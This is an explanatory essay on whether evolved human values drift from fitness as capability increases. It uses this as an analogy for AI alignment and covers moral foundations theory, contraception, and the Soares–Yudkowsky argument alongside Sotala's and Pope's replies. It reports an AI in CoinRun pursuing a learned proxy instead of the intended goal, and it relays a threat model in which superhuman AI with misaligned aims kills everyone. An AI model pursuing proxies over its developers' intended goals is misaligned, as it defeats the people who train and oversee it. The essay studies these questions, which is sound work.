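# Can values that evolution did not directly select drift as cognitive capability increases?

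## Fitness, by-products and what it means for a value to drift

Value drift is a change over time in what an agent or a lineage values, or in what its values lead it to do. Natural selection works through differences in reproduction, but people rarely act to pass on their genes. They act on hunger, affection, disgust, loyalty and a sense of what is fair. Some of these motives spread because they helped earlier humans leave descendants. Others may be by-products of traits that did so, such as a capacity for abstract thought, and many more come from culture.

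Biologists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about what happens to such motives when the creatures that have them become more capable. The motives might lead people further and further from what would maximise reproduction, or stay roughly as selection left them. AI researchers also study the question, because training shapes what a system pursues in ways its designers do not fully control.

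### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection occurs when individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some of the differences affect how many offspring survive. For example, birds spot pale moths more easily than dark ones on soot-blackened trees. Suppose every pale moth leaves three surviving offspring, every dark moth leaves four, and offspring always match their parents. A population that starts half pale and half dark will then be about 88 per cent dark after seven generations, without any moth intending the change.

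An organism's fitness is its genetic contribution to later generations. Counting offspring gives a first measure of it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* explains why this measure is slightly misleading. One reason is luck. Most philosophers of biology treat fitness as a propensity, like fragility. A fragile glass may never break, and a fit animal may die in a flood before it reproduces. Another reason is that a bird that hatches more chicks than it can feed may lose them all, when a smaller brood would have lived. Variation from year to year also matters. In an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, one organism has two offspring every year, while another has one in odd years and three in even years. Both average two, but the steady line grows faster because it multiplies by four (2 × 2) over each pair of years, while the other multiplies by only three (1 × 3).

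A small family therefore does not prove low fitness, because fitness depends on how a line of descent does in the long run. Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey define an individual's fitness as the average rate at which its descendants multiply as the number of generations grows without limit, with every possible line of descent weighted by its probability. Nobody can observe that rate, so studies of human families have to estimate it from a few generations at best.

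Genes also travel through relatives. A sterile worker ant leaves no offspring at all, yet by tending the queen she helps to raise sisters who carry many of the same genes. The biologist William Hamilton worked out in 1964 when help of this kind can spread. In the simple version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives, a gene for helping spreads if

b > c / r

where c is the helper's loss in expected offspring, b is the recipient's gain, and r is their relatedness, meaning the probability that the two share a given gene by descent from a common ancestor. For full siblings, and for parent and child, r is 1/2. For first cousins it is 1/8. Giving up one expected child can therefore pay, in this genetic bookkeeping, if it brings a sibling more than two extra children or a cousin more than eight. For a stranger r is close to zero, and no realistic benefit is large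 enough. Hamilton's inclusive fitness adds all of this up: an individual's own fitness plus its effects on everybody else's, each effect weighted by r.

Hamilton's rule describes which genes spread, but it doesn't specify what goes on in the helper's head, and the helper need not calculate r. A bird that feeds whatever gapes in its nest will nearly always feed its own chicks, so selection can favour the habit even in a bird that cannot recognise kin. Cuckoos exploit this habit by laying their eggs in other birds' nests, where the hosts feed the cuckoo chicks. A hungry mouth in the nest is a proxy, something an animal responds to because it was correlated with fitness in past conditions. That correlation can weaken or disappear when conditions change.

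### Selected, carried along or learned

Hearts pump blood, and they also make a thumping noise. Every animal with a heart had both traits, so both became common, but only the pumping helped animals survive and reproduce. *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober, 2010) describes this as selection *for* pumping but merely selection *of* the noise. A directly selected disposition, like the pumping, spread because it raised fitness itself, while a by-product, like the noise, spread because it accompanied something that did. This happens often, since one gene can have two effects of which only one is useful, and two genes can sit so close together on a chromosome that offspring tend to inherit both.

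Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini rejected this distinction in their book *What Darwin Got Wrong*. They argued that if two traits always occur together, a mindless process like natural selection cannot pick one over the other, so there is no fact about which of them it selected for. Sober replies that "selection for" is a claim about causes, and that scientists routinely separate causes from the things that accompany them. A biologist could muffle the heart and leave it pumping, or stop the pumping and leave the noise, and see which change harms the animal. That seems right about hearts, but it helps less with morality, because nobody can remove a person's conscience, leave the intelligence intact and measure the effect on reproduction. Claims that a moral disposition is a by-product rest on comparison and inference, so they deserve less confidence than the claim that the heart's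 noise is one.

A trait's usefulness today does not settle whether selection built it for that use, either. Sober and Wilson, in *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*, say that calling a trait an adaptation makes a claim about its past, while calling it adaptive makes a claim about how it will affect survival and reproduction. Earthworms improve the soil, but their guts evolved because they fed the worms. Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, gave that name to traits that are useful now but evolved for another role or were not selected for any. Their oldest example, from Darwin, is the unfused joints in a young mammal's skull, which help it through the birth canal. Young birds and reptiles have these joints too, although they only have to climb out of an egg, so the joints are an exaptation for birth.

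An exaptation can later come under selection. Gould and Vrba sketch a history, without claiming it is true, in which feathers first kept an animal warm, then helped it catch insects, and then helped it fly, with selection reshaping them at each step. Something similar could have happened to a moral disposition. Concern for strangers might have begun as a by-product of concern for one's children and later increased fitness by improving people's reputations, and selection would then have started to maintain it. Whether evolution directly selected a trait may therefore have different answers for the trait's origin and its later maintenance.

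People learn many other values from parents, neighbours, books and experience. Haidt and Joseph (2004), in *Intuitive ethics*, describe an old debate about where moral ideas come from. One view is that similar moral ideas appear across the world because every society has to divide power, raise children and settle disputes, and societies often reach similar solutions. The other is that evolution built ideas about harm, fairness and authority into the mind, and children develop them even if no adult teaches them.

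The two positions can be combined. In an experiment by Susan Mineka and Michael Cook, young rhesus monkeys with no fear of snakes became afraid of a plastic snake after watching a single video of an adult monkey reacting to it with fear. Other young monkeys saw an adult react with the same fear to plastic flowers, but did not become afraid of the flowers. The monkeys had to learn to fear snakes, but they were already disposed to learn that fear. Learned human values may often depend on evolved dispositions in the same way, so a value can be both learned and evolved.

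### Moral foundations

Studying the drift of moral values requires a list of them. Research on intelligence, culture and language models often uses the list from moral foundations theory, which Haidt and Joseph first proposed in 2004. *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013), the fullest early statement of the theory, compares morality to taste, because cuisines differ enormously but all have to please a tongue with the same few receptors. The theory makes four claims. The first is that the human mind has a "first draft" of morality, organised before experience, and the second is that culture then edits this draft. The third is that moral judgements arise mostly as quick intuitions, which reasoning then justifies. The fourth is that there are several foundations because human ancestors faced several recurring social problems.

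The original list had five. The last column of the table shows how a later questionnaire, the MFQ-2, divides them.

| Foundation | Recurring problem | Typical emotions | In the MFQ-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting dependent children | Compassion for the victim, anger at the perpetrator | Care |
| Fairness | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Anger, gratitude, guilt | Equality and proportionality |
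| Loyalty | Forming cohesive coalitions | Group pride, rage at traitors | Loyalty |
| Authority | Getting on within hierarchies | Respect, fear | Authority |
| Purity (or sanctity) | Avoiding communicable disease | Disgust | Purity |

In moral foundations theory, each foundation has original triggers, the things it evolved to respond to, and current triggers, which are everything that sets it off now. The original trigger for care is distress in one's own child, but its current triggers include baby seals. A directly selected disposition can therefore produce, as a by-product, concern that selection never favoured as such, much as the heart makes a sound when it pumps blood.

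Graham and colleagues expected their list to change. In 2023, *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, by Atari, Haidt and colleagues, split fairness into equality and proportionality. Equality is the intuition that people should get equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality is the intuition that they should get what their merit or contribution has earned. Across 19 nations, the correlation between people's scores on the two averaged only 0.21, lower than we would expect if they were a single concern. The correlation was about zero in Belgium and highest, at 0.47, in the United Arab Emirates.

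The split is part of the MFQ-2, the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each of 36 statements describes them, with six statements for each of the six foundations. Atari and colleagues developed the questionnaire with people in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, then gave it to 3,902 people in 19 other nations. They surveyed about 205 people per nation and balanced each sample by age, gender and political leaning. A final study added Canada, bringing the total to 25 populations.

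People valued care nearly everywhere. National averages ran from 3.6 in Peru to 4.4 in Egypt, apart from Japan, whose respondents gave low ratings to almost everything. Purity ranged more widely, from 2.5 in Ireland to 4.2 in Egypt, and it rose more steeply than any other foundation with a nation's cultural distance from the United States. Atari and colleagues advise caution in comparing national purity scores, because they checked whether people with the same underlying level of concern would answer alike in different countries, and purity did poorly. They accept mismatches in up to 25 per cent of a foundation's item parameters, but on the check of baseline answers purity had nearly 40 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for care. The two purity statements most closely related to the overall purity factor praise chastity and virginity before marriage, while those about natural medicines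 and the body as a temple are only weakly related to it. A high score therefore largely reflects attitudes to sex, which are quite different from an aversion to waste and diseased people.

The questionnaire records what people say they value at one moment. National differences in their answers could arise if people inherit a shared set of values that cultures then modify, but also if people inherit less and are taught more. These differences alone cannot show that any value has drifted.

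### Three ways for a value to drift

"Values drift" can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement on this subject comes from people who have different ones in mind. (Biologists also use "drift" for random change in how common a gene is. That can contribute to one kind of value drift, but it is a separate idea.)

The inherited disposition itself may change because selection on it has weakened. Selection keeps a trait stable by removing variants that do worse. When those variants no longer do worse, they persist, and the typical disposition can shift over many generations. For example, if medicine and public welfare keep alive children whose parents respond weakly to their distress, a weak caring response reduces the number of descendants less than it used to, and it could become more common. This would be drift in the disposition, and detecting it would require finding a change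 in heritable tendencies and ruling out a change in upbringing.

A disposition can also stay the same while new options change what it leads to. Children are born preferring sweet things to bitter ones, and Graham and colleagues note that no role model or lesson about healthy eating undoes the preference. It leads a child to ripe fruit when the options are wild foods, but would lead the same child to sweets in a sweet shop. This is drift in results, which can happen within a year and should reverse if the new options disappear.

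Or the agent may come to endorse different values through learning or reflection, which is drift in endorsement. For example, somebody who grew up eating meat may become convinced that the suffering of animals matters and stop eating meat. This kind of drift should outlast the circumstances that produced it, and the person will usually defend the new value as an improvement. How often reflection causes the change is open to dispute. If Graham and colleagues are right that reasoning mostly follows intuition, much apparent reflection is culture changing people's intuitions, and people find the arguments afterwards.

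None of the three kinds of drift has to reduce fitness. For example, someone who converts to a religion that prizes large families has drifted in endorsement, but will probably have more descendants as a result.

"Capability" is also ambiguous. It can mean an individual's intelligence, a society's knowledge or an AI model's ability, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about the others. A woman of ordinary intelligence with a pharmacy nearby can control her fertility in ways that even the most intelligent people of the seventeenth century could not. If family sizes fall after the pharmacy opens, that is evidence about the options a society's knowledge creates, not about whether more intelligent people want fewer children. An AI model's ability, meaning how well it models, plans and carries out tasks, differs even more from the other two. A language model has no genes and so no biological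 fitness. The nearest counterpart is the standard by which its training rewards it, so anyone who describes a model's values as drifting has to specify what the drift is measured against.

### An adopted child

A woman who adopts an unrelated infant will spend some twenty years and a large part of her income on the child. Her relatedness to the child, r in Hamilton's rule, is about zero, so the adoption lowers her inclusive fitness if it means she has fewer children of her own or gives less help to nieces and nephews. If she could not have had children and has no relatives in need of help, it may barely affect her fitness. Even then she is not actively maximising her fitness, because her effort goes into raising a child who carries someone else's genes.

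Nothing about the adoption suggests that her disposition to care has drifted. An infant's crying and helplessness move her as they would have moved her great-grandmother, and her response is no more discriminating than a host bird's response to a chick in its nest. Even a million adoptions could take place without any change in the inherited disposition. To show drift, a researcher would have to find that people now inherit a different tendency to care, whether weaker, stronger or less tied to kin, and that relaxed selection caused the change.

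Drift in results is much easier to find. An adoption agency, a court, savings and perhaps a photograph from another country let a woman adopt an infant. A response that selection favoured because it protected people's own children now benefits an unrelated child. The relevant capability here is her society's, and her own intelligence plays little part. However, people have taken in other people's children for a very long time, so the claim has to be that new options changed how often this happens or how distantly related the children are. Testing that would require counts.

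Suppose she could have had a child of her own, and planned to, until she read and thought about children without families and concluded that genetic relatedness is no reason to prefer one child to another. This change in her values is drift in endorsement. One way to distinguish it from the previous case is to ask whether she would have adopted the same child if the agency had offered her the infant ten years earlier. If so, the new option explains the adoption; otherwise, the change in her values does. Her intelligence may have contributed to that change, but so may her friends and the books she happened to read.

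So for the same adoption, the answer to whether values drift as capability increases is "no", "yes" or "possibly", depending on which kind of drift and whose capability the question is about. The adoption is also hard to classify by origin. Selection favoured the response to infants in distress, but its extension to unrelated infants looks like a by-product, and she learned her conviction about kinship.

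Four views compete on whether values drift as capability increases. The first is that values diverge from fitness once agents become more capable, because agents can then satisfy the drives that served reproduction under old conditions in new ways that do not serve it. The second is that people keep the drives they inherited, including the desire for children, so new powers change the balance between those drives but can change behaviour only so much. The third, held by the biologist Francisco Ayala, is that the capacity for morality is a by-product of intelligence, which leaves people free to base moral norms on reason. The fourth is that selection on genes and cultures never stopped acting on moral dispositions and keeps them close to what is advantageous.

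## The view that values part from fitness once agents can do more

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky have made the best-known case that greater capability separates values from fitness. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI, and Soares is its president. They expect training to leave AI systems with aims their designers did not intend, and they cite human evolution as the one known case of an optimising process producing general intelligence. Their claims about humans could be right even if their conclusion about AI is wrong.

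### The argument from contraception

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), begins with apes that eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good. The apes cannot do either for the sake of their genes, since they cannot understand how eating and sex lead to more descendants. Humans can understand this, but they did not switch to eating and having sex for that reason. They invented condoms, and they would resist anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations of fitness.

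Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that human behaviour diverged from reproductive success late in the rise of modern humans. By his rough figures, farming arrived 40,000 years into that 50,000-year rise, and the divergence did not follow immediately. It came later, when contraception and much other technology appeared too quickly for selection to respond, and people began to reflect more on themselves and take more of their values from culture. If he is right, the link between drives and fitness could hold for tens of thousands of years and still fail within a few generations.

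Both writers also explain why abilities should carry over to new situations better than aims do. A hunter who is wrong about where deer drink comes home hungry and has a reason to change his mind, but nothing similar corrects a hunter who cares more about the chase than about his descendants, because his hunts go as planned. Soares adds that capable minds should come to think in similar ways, because they can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, but nothing comparable draws them towards the same goals. He observes that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to stop enjoying good meals and eat only when it helps them reproduce.

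The argument has four premises:

1. Natural selection acted on reproductive outcomes.
2. It produced drives that went along with fitness in ancestral conditions.
3. Greater capability opens options in which that link breaks.
4. People who come to understand fitness do not adopt it as their aim.

On this view, capable people will use their new powers to satisfy their drives, whether or not this helps them reproduce. This is mainly drift in results, because the inherited drives can stay unchanged. Yudkowsky's remarks about reflection and culture also describe some drift in endorsement, but the condom example doesn't depend on it.

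### The 2025 version

Yudkowsky and Soares restate the argument in "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The *IABIED Book Review* retells the chapter's story of two aliens who try to predict what humans will want once they have evolved. One alien expects humans to care only about fitness, and so to eat only nourishing food and have sex only to conceive. The other expects them to have various drives, which they will keep satisfying for their own sake even after they understand fitness. The second alien is right, since people use contraception and eat sucralose, a sweetener with no calories.

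The premises have not changed since 2022, but the book also stresses how hard it is to predict which drives will emerge. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's example is the peacock's tail, which nobody could have foreseen from the rules of selection alone. This is different from claiming that drives diverge from fitness. The tail makes a peacock easier for predators to catch, but it spread because peacocks that had one left more offspring.

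An obvious objection is that many people want children. Yudkowsky and Soares answer it in *A lot of people want kids*, part of the book's online supplement, by imagining a treatment that prevents every illness and leaves the personality unchanged, but replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery. They expect that parents almost everywhere would eventually give it to their children, which would show that parents want children rather than copies of their own genes. A guess about an imaginary treatment is weak evidence, but adoptive parents already love children who did not inherit their genes.

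### How well the premises hold

The premise about reproductive outcomes is hard to dispute if it means only that variants which leave more descendants become more common. Soares and Yudkowsky often put it more strongly, comparing fitness to a loss function, the score that a training process is designed to reduce. Kaj Sotala objects to this comparison in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. Soares agrees in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) that evolution can't want anything. This doesn't defeat his argument, but it means that "parting from fitness" is doing worse on a measure that biologists apply, not abandoning a goal that someone gave humans.

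Yudkowsky and Soares defend the premise about drives in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of the supplement. The ancestors of squirrels had to survive winter long before their brains could connect winter, food and mating. Those with a slight urge to hide nuts survived more often, so the urge spread. Similarly, evolution could link pleasure to the taste of sugar far more easily than it could build a concept of nutrition and link pleasure to that. The resulting drives can be crude. Some studies suggest that squirrels leave more than 70 per cent of the nuts they hide unrecovered. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that experimenters have silenced.

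According to an article in *Discover*, a common summary of sociobiology in the 1970s was that people strive to spread their genes. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rejected that idea in the late 1980s, according to a comment on Soares's essay, and argued that minds contain many separate adaptations for things like food, mates and kin. The evidence for such adaptations is good for food and sex but much weaker for moral dispositions, because nobody can measure how closely anger at a cheat correlated with reproduction 50,000 years ago.

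Contraception is a good example of capability breaking the link between sex and conception. As long as sex reliably led to babies, a desire for sex and a tendency to care for infants could secure most of a person's reproductive success, and a strong wish to have children would have added less. Sperm banks show a similar gap between what people want and what spreads their genes. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the banks have to pay donors, whereas men who mainly wanted to spread their genes would pay to donate.

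However, the relevant capability here is a society's knowledge, not an individual's intelligence, and not every advance weakens the link between values and fitness. Farming fed more children, and vaccines help parents keep their children alive, which they already wanted to do. Even contraception can raise fitness if a couple use it to delay a birth until they can support the child, much as a bird may raise more chicks from a smaller brood. Contraception shows that new options can break the link, but determining whether they have done so on balance requires data on children and grandchildren.

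The link can also break without any gain in capability. The *IABIED Book Review* describes a 2022 experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game in which researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin. During training, they always put the coin at the end of the level. When they later placed it at random, the AI still ran to the end and rarely got the coin. It had learned a proxy, which fits the argument, but it was no more capable than before, and only the coin's position had changed.

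Soares supports the last premise with thought experiments. In one, somebody offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a reasoning module that is better at finding safe places with plenty of food. They will also compensate for any resulting loss in your attractiveness to mates. Soares would refuse, and he expects most people would too. In another, he asks whether you would agree to die so that something else could use your atoms to spread your genes as widely as possible.

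Refusals of this kind are not conclusive. People who let strangers alter their brains would probably leave fewer descendants, so a person who did maximise fitness might refuse out of caution. People's responses to real and safe opportunities to have more children are better evidence, and few men try to father hundreds of children through sperm banks. There may be exceptions. An essay now titled *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers* argued that some people do maximise fitness, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a handful of people may care deeply about passing on their genes.

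A few exceptions could matter in the long run, even though they do not refute a claim about what people typically want. If the wish for many children is partly heritable, the people who have it will contribute more to later generations. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly misaligned* therefore argues that natural selection will eventually reassert itself unless people coordinate to prevent it. The premise also rests on a short record. Hamilton defined inclusive fitness only in 1964, so people have had about two generations to understand it and decline to pursue it.

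### An example with numbers

Suppose a forager always eats the sweetest food available. Each food has one score for sweetness and another for how much it adds to the forager's fitness. Both scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.5. A food's expected fitness score is then half its sweetness score, so a food that scores 2 for sweetness scores 1 for fitness on average.

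If the forager has ten foods to choose from, the sweetest will have a sweetness score of about 1.54 on average, and so an expected fitness score of 0.77. A forager who could detect fitness directly would get 1.54. In general,

expected fitness = ρ × m(n)

where ρ is the correlation and m(n) is the average highest score among n foods. For 1,000 foods m(n) is 3.24, so choosing by sweetness gives an expected fitness of 1.62 when 3.24 is attainable. The shortfall has grown from 0.77 to 1.62, but the forager's fitness has more than doubled, and the forager still gets half of what is attainable.

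This calculation assumes that the new foods resemble the old ones. Suppose instead that 990 of the 1,000 foods come from factories. Their sweetness scores have the same average and spread as those of the original ten, but sweetness may be a worse predictor of their effect on fitness. The sweetest food will come from a factory 99 times out of 100.

| Correlation among the factory foods | Expected fitness of the sweetest of all 1,000 foods |
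|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.62 |
| 0.2 | 0.66 |
| 0 | 0.02 |
| −0.2 | −0.63 |

With only the original ten foods, the forager's expected fitness was 0.77. The factories therefore make the forager worse off if the correlation among their foods is below about 0.23, even if it is positive. But with any positive correlation, enough foods make up for the loss. At a correlation of 0.2, the forager is back to 0.77 with about 10,000 foods. Only a negative correlation makes expected fitness keep falling as the number of foods grows, and leaves the forager worse off than someone who picks a food at random.

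The distribution of errors also matters. If sweetness is usually a fair guide to fitness but is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount, the sweetest food in a very large set will usually be one of these errors. Its expected benefit to fitness then falls back towards the average, even though sweetness and fitness are positively correlated overall. Sucralose, for example, is hundreds of times sweeter than sugar but provides no energy.

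The argument that values diverge from fitness requires only a growing shortfall. Soares's modest claim is that people regularly trade fitness for other things, which is true whenever the correlation is less than perfect. His stronger claim is that if an AI valued goodness only in the way that people value fitness, the future would not be particularly good, because small mismatches grow when an agent searches for extremes. He similarly said on the podcast *Clearer Thinking* that a small gap between what people pursued and what helped them became large once they could make Oreos and Doritos. A growing shortfall is also enough for the stronger claim, if "not particularly good" means far below what was possible.

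Yudkowsky and Soares also predict that superhuman AI would kill everyone, which does not follow from a growing shortfall. A forager who gets 1.62 when 3.24 is possible is still better off than one who gets 0.77. Their prediction requires fitness, or its counterpart for an AI, to fall, so the new options must differ in kind from the old ones. The condom is meant to show that such options exist, but one example cannot show how common they are. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* replies that humans are enormously successful when measured by the number of copies of their genes. By that measure, humans have so far been like the forager whose fitness rose as the choice of foods grew.

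It is also unclear how much the human case reveals about AI. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes the comparison because culture let humans pass on what they learned, while earlier animals lost most of it at death. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training is more like the work of a breeder than like natural selection. A breeder who dislikes how a litter of puppies behaves can change which dogs breed next, whereas no one was overseeing human evolution to adjust our drives when condoms appeared.

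### Values that selection never tied to fitness

Hunger and sexual desire are directly selected drives, so the contraception argument does not automatically apply to by-products. Yudkowsky and Soares blur this difference when they call human goals in general "historical byproducts" of evolution, since they include the taste for sugar, which spread because it helped people survive. Empathy, as they explain it in *Human Values Are Contingent*, is closer to a by-product in the narrower sense. They guess that early humans and their ancestors needed to predict one another, and that the easiest way was to use their own brains as a model of other people's. But the brain did not fully separate imagined feelings from real ones, so people wince when they see somebody drop a rock on their toe. If this guess is right, selection favoured the ability to predict others, and the wince was a side effect.

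Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that something similar happened with kindness, as friendship, romantic love and love of family blurred into a general goodwill. Aliens who were better at mathematics when they began to live in groups might instead have evolved exact instincts about kinship, caring for each individual in proportion to the genes they shared. They would follow Hamilton's rule closely and might feel nothing for strangers. Yudkowsky and Soares think kindness towards everyone runs at least slightly against what natural selection favours. They also think culture played a large part in it, including the Christian belief that God made all human beings, which helped to end slavery.

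We can't assume that a by-product correlated with fitness in ancestral conditions. The wince could persist under selection as long as predicting other people raised fitness more than the wince reduced it. The correlation between following one's empathy and fitness could therefore have been positive, zero or slightly negative. If it was zero, a person who chooses by empathy has an expected fitness score of 0 whether there are ten options or a thousand. The expected shortfall from the fittest option still grows from 1.54 to 3.24, even though the correlation has not weakened.

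Capability matters more if the correlation is slightly negative. At −0.1, the expected fitness score is −0.15 with ten options and −0.32 with a thousand, so a loss of fitness that was once negligible more than doubles. Someone who felt for a stranger 50,000 years ago could share some meat, but today the same feeling can lead a person to give a tenth of their income to people on another continent. Selection might also be slow to remove the feeling, because people who felt less for others might be worse at predicting them.

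A value that began as a by-product could also increase fitness. If generosity to strangers improves a person's reputation, generosity correlates positively with fitness, and more opportunities to be generous would increase fitness. A value's origin as a by-product therefore makes its effect on fitness harder to predict, but does not imply that the effect is bad.

Whether empathy is such a case depends on its history, which is uncertain. If moral foundations theory is right that care was originally triggered by the distress of one's own children, only caring about strangers is a by-product. A parent's concern for a crying baby should then still promote fitness even in a rich society, while concern for distant strangers may never have done so.

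## The view that inherited drives persist and limit the divergence

Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, sees mostly continuity in the same facts about food, sex and contraception. He argues that people still want what their ancestors wanted, and that modern conditions have only changed how much weight each desire gets. New powers give people new ways to act on old drives, but the drives limit how far behaviour can move. Two other writers on AI, Quintin Pope and Jacob Cannell, also deny that human evolution is a warning about AI, but they disagree with Sotala and with each other about how closely humans have kept to fitness.

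### What fitness measures

Sotala's main example is a breeder who likes pale moths. Each moth carries two copies of a colour gene, which comes in a pale version and a dark one. Of 100 moths, 36 have two pale copies, 48 have one of each, and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder lets all of the first group breed, three quarters of the second, and half of the third. If every breeding moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, the original 120 pale copies become 5,400 and the original 80 dark copies become 2,600. The pale version's fitness is therefore 45 (5,400 / 120), and the dark version's is 32.5 (2,600 / 80).

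The breeder wanted pale moths, not a fitness of 45, and the two numbers measure how strongly her choices favoured pale moths. The arithmetic is the same if birds do the choosing, so Sotala concludes that fitness measures the strength of selection and is not its target. What selection favours also keeps changing. It favoured dark moths when there was soot, then pale ones again when the air became cleaner.

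Selection can lower a population's average fitness. In a textbook case that Sotala cites, a few bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. The neighbours die, leaving more water and nutrients for the new trees, which spread. Once every plant has a trunk, they all shade one another, and each grows wood with energy that could have gone into fruit, so the trees have fewer offspring than the bushes had.

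If evolution had no single goal, humans cannot have abandoned it. A commenter on Sotala's essay replied that the breeder is a misleading example, because she picks a colour and reproduction follows from her choice, whereas in nature dark moths spread because birds overlook them against the soot. The favoured colour changes, but it is always favoured because it helps moths survive and reproduce. The commenter compared this to AlphaGo, a program that learned the game Go by playing against itself. A tactic might win early in training and fail later, but the training always rewards winning. Sotala answered that selection can favour a bacterial toxin at one time and its absence at another, which is more like rewarding AlphaGo for losing.

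The commenter seems to be right that reproduction is the common factor. Sotala's argument therefore shows that humans did not abandon a goal, but it leaves open whether they are now less successful at reproducing.

### Family size before modern contraception

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still uses contraception as an example of human objectives that were once aligned with leaving more offspring and no longer are. Sotala thinks this gets the history wrong, because people limited their families long before modern contraception. He cites *The Anthropology of Childhood*, which reports that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed three children per family. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, researchers counted 54 infanticides in 141 births.

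A desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving descendants, because a baby dies if nobody looks after it. Sotala lists two further desires, to have children and to care for children, including other people's. Contraception separates sex from reproduction but leaves both desires in place. He cites a 2022 study in which only 22 per cent of respondents neither had children nor wanted any.

The number of children people want has varied too. Foragers, who have to carry small children from camp to camp and feed them well into their teens, have smaller families than farmers, whose children soon start to work. Sotala infers that people inherited a way of weighing children against other things that responds to conditions, rather than a fixed wish for many children. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that wealth is making modern people more like foragers again. If so, the same inherited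 response that kept forager families small is keeping modern families small.

Another commenter objected that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, because the mother has already gone through a dangerous and exhausting pregnancy. Sotala agreed that the two are not equivalent. A bigger problem for his argument is that a response can persist after it stops serving fitness.

Suppose that in a family with n children, a fraction n/k die before adulthood, so the number of survivors is

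n × (1 − n/k)

The number of surviving children is highest when family size, n, is half of k. If k is 8 for foragers and 16 for farmers, the best family size is four children for foragers, of whom two survive, and eight for farmers, of whom four survive. People who have fewer children when each one is a heavier burden could come close to the best number in both settings. In a city where almost every child survives but needs twenty years of schooling, people with the same tendency would have two children because each is a heavy burden, although a couple with eight would leave about four times as many descendants in the next generation. The inherited response is the same, but a heavy burden no longer means that another child would probably die. The results drift while the response persists, which is compatible with Sotala's account.

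### Deep values and learned strategies

Sotala divides human values into two levels. Deep values, such as the desires for love, respect and power, stay fairly constant. Emotional reactions, tastes and identities are strategies that people learn for satisfying those desires. People can replace these strategies when others start to work better, though inherited temperament may limit how far they can change. He imagines a tribal warrior who is disgusted by modern office life because men in his own society won respect by fighting. If the warrior found that he could win love and respect in the new society without fighting, his disgust might fade.

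On this model, much of what looks like drift in endorsement is only a change of strategy. But almost any conduct will fit some deep value, since a man can seek respect by raiding a village or by founding a hospital. A proper test would list the deep values in advance and look for a society that lacked one. Sotala offers evidence of roughly this kind. Modern readers can follow the motives of characters in Homer and the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, and anthropologists who live with remote peoples come to understand how they think. This suggests that people everywhere share many motives, but not that those motives restrict conduct very much, since readers can understand Homer's heroes even when they are sacking a city.

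The model applies to by-products as well as to directly selected drives. If empathy began as a side effect of predicting other people, someone born with it will still have it for life and learn ways to act on it. The two could differ over many generations, because selection removes variants that badly weaken hunger but might do little to remove variants that weaken a by-product.

### One drive, many possible acts

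The commenter who brought up AlphaGo also gave the best reply to the claim that persistent drives constrain behaviour. Drives such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death don't prescribe a particular act, as the drives to breathe and blink nearly do. Selection could favour curiosity because it led people to find out which plants were edible, but each person still has to work out how to act on it. The same drive can therefore lead to new behaviour when the facts change.

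The commenter's example was disease eradication. For almost all of human history, nobody could eradicate a disease, few people understood what caused one, and an observer would have seen no sign of a drive to do so. Then, within a few generations, people learned to mass-produce vaccines, set up international bodies to coordinate their use, and eliminated smallpox. No new drive had evolved in that time; curiosity, altruism and the fear of death had always existed, but they now led people to do something entirely new.

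Sotala replied that earlier people would have recognised the motive. If they had heard a story about a group that used magic to destroy a disease for ever, they would have understood why, and those who had lost relatives to that disease might have cheered. He added that people sailed across the Pacific to unknown islands long before anyone flew to the Moon. He thinks people would generally be happy with the result if an AI extended its drives in ways as easy to understand as these.

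This reply works well for the motive but less well for its results. Someone with the same altruism might decide that it is wrong to bring children into a world with so much suffering. Earlier people could have understood her reasons too, but she would have no descendants. The smallpox example shows that we cannot predict from people's drives alone what they will do with new powers, or whether it will help them reproduce. It does not show a loss of fitness, since vaccination kept a great many children alive.

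Sotala also admits that his imagined listeners might wonder why the group would cure all of humanity and not just its own tribe. The one feature of the story that might puzzle them is concern for strangers, which is the part of care most likely to be a by-product rather than something selection favoured.

### A weak claim and a strong one

In the same exchange, Sotala separated two claims that he thought people often confuse. The weak claim is that a drive keeps operating after its effects on fitness have changed. Behaviour may therefore diverge from fitness by some unknown amount, and an AI trained to pursue an aim in one setting may not pursue it in another. The strong claim is that humans now act in ways completely unrelated to what evolution selected for, so we should expect an AI's behaviour to depart so far from its intended goal that the goal is practically unrecognisable in it.

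He accepts the weak claim but rejects the strong one for three reasons. First, selection never consistently favoured any one thing that people could have abandoned. Second, people still pursue most of what it did favour, including having children. Third, humans inherited a mixture of competing desires, so someone who puts another desire ahead of having children is still acting on what selection produced. Developers, by contrast, could train an AI towards one explicit aim from the start.

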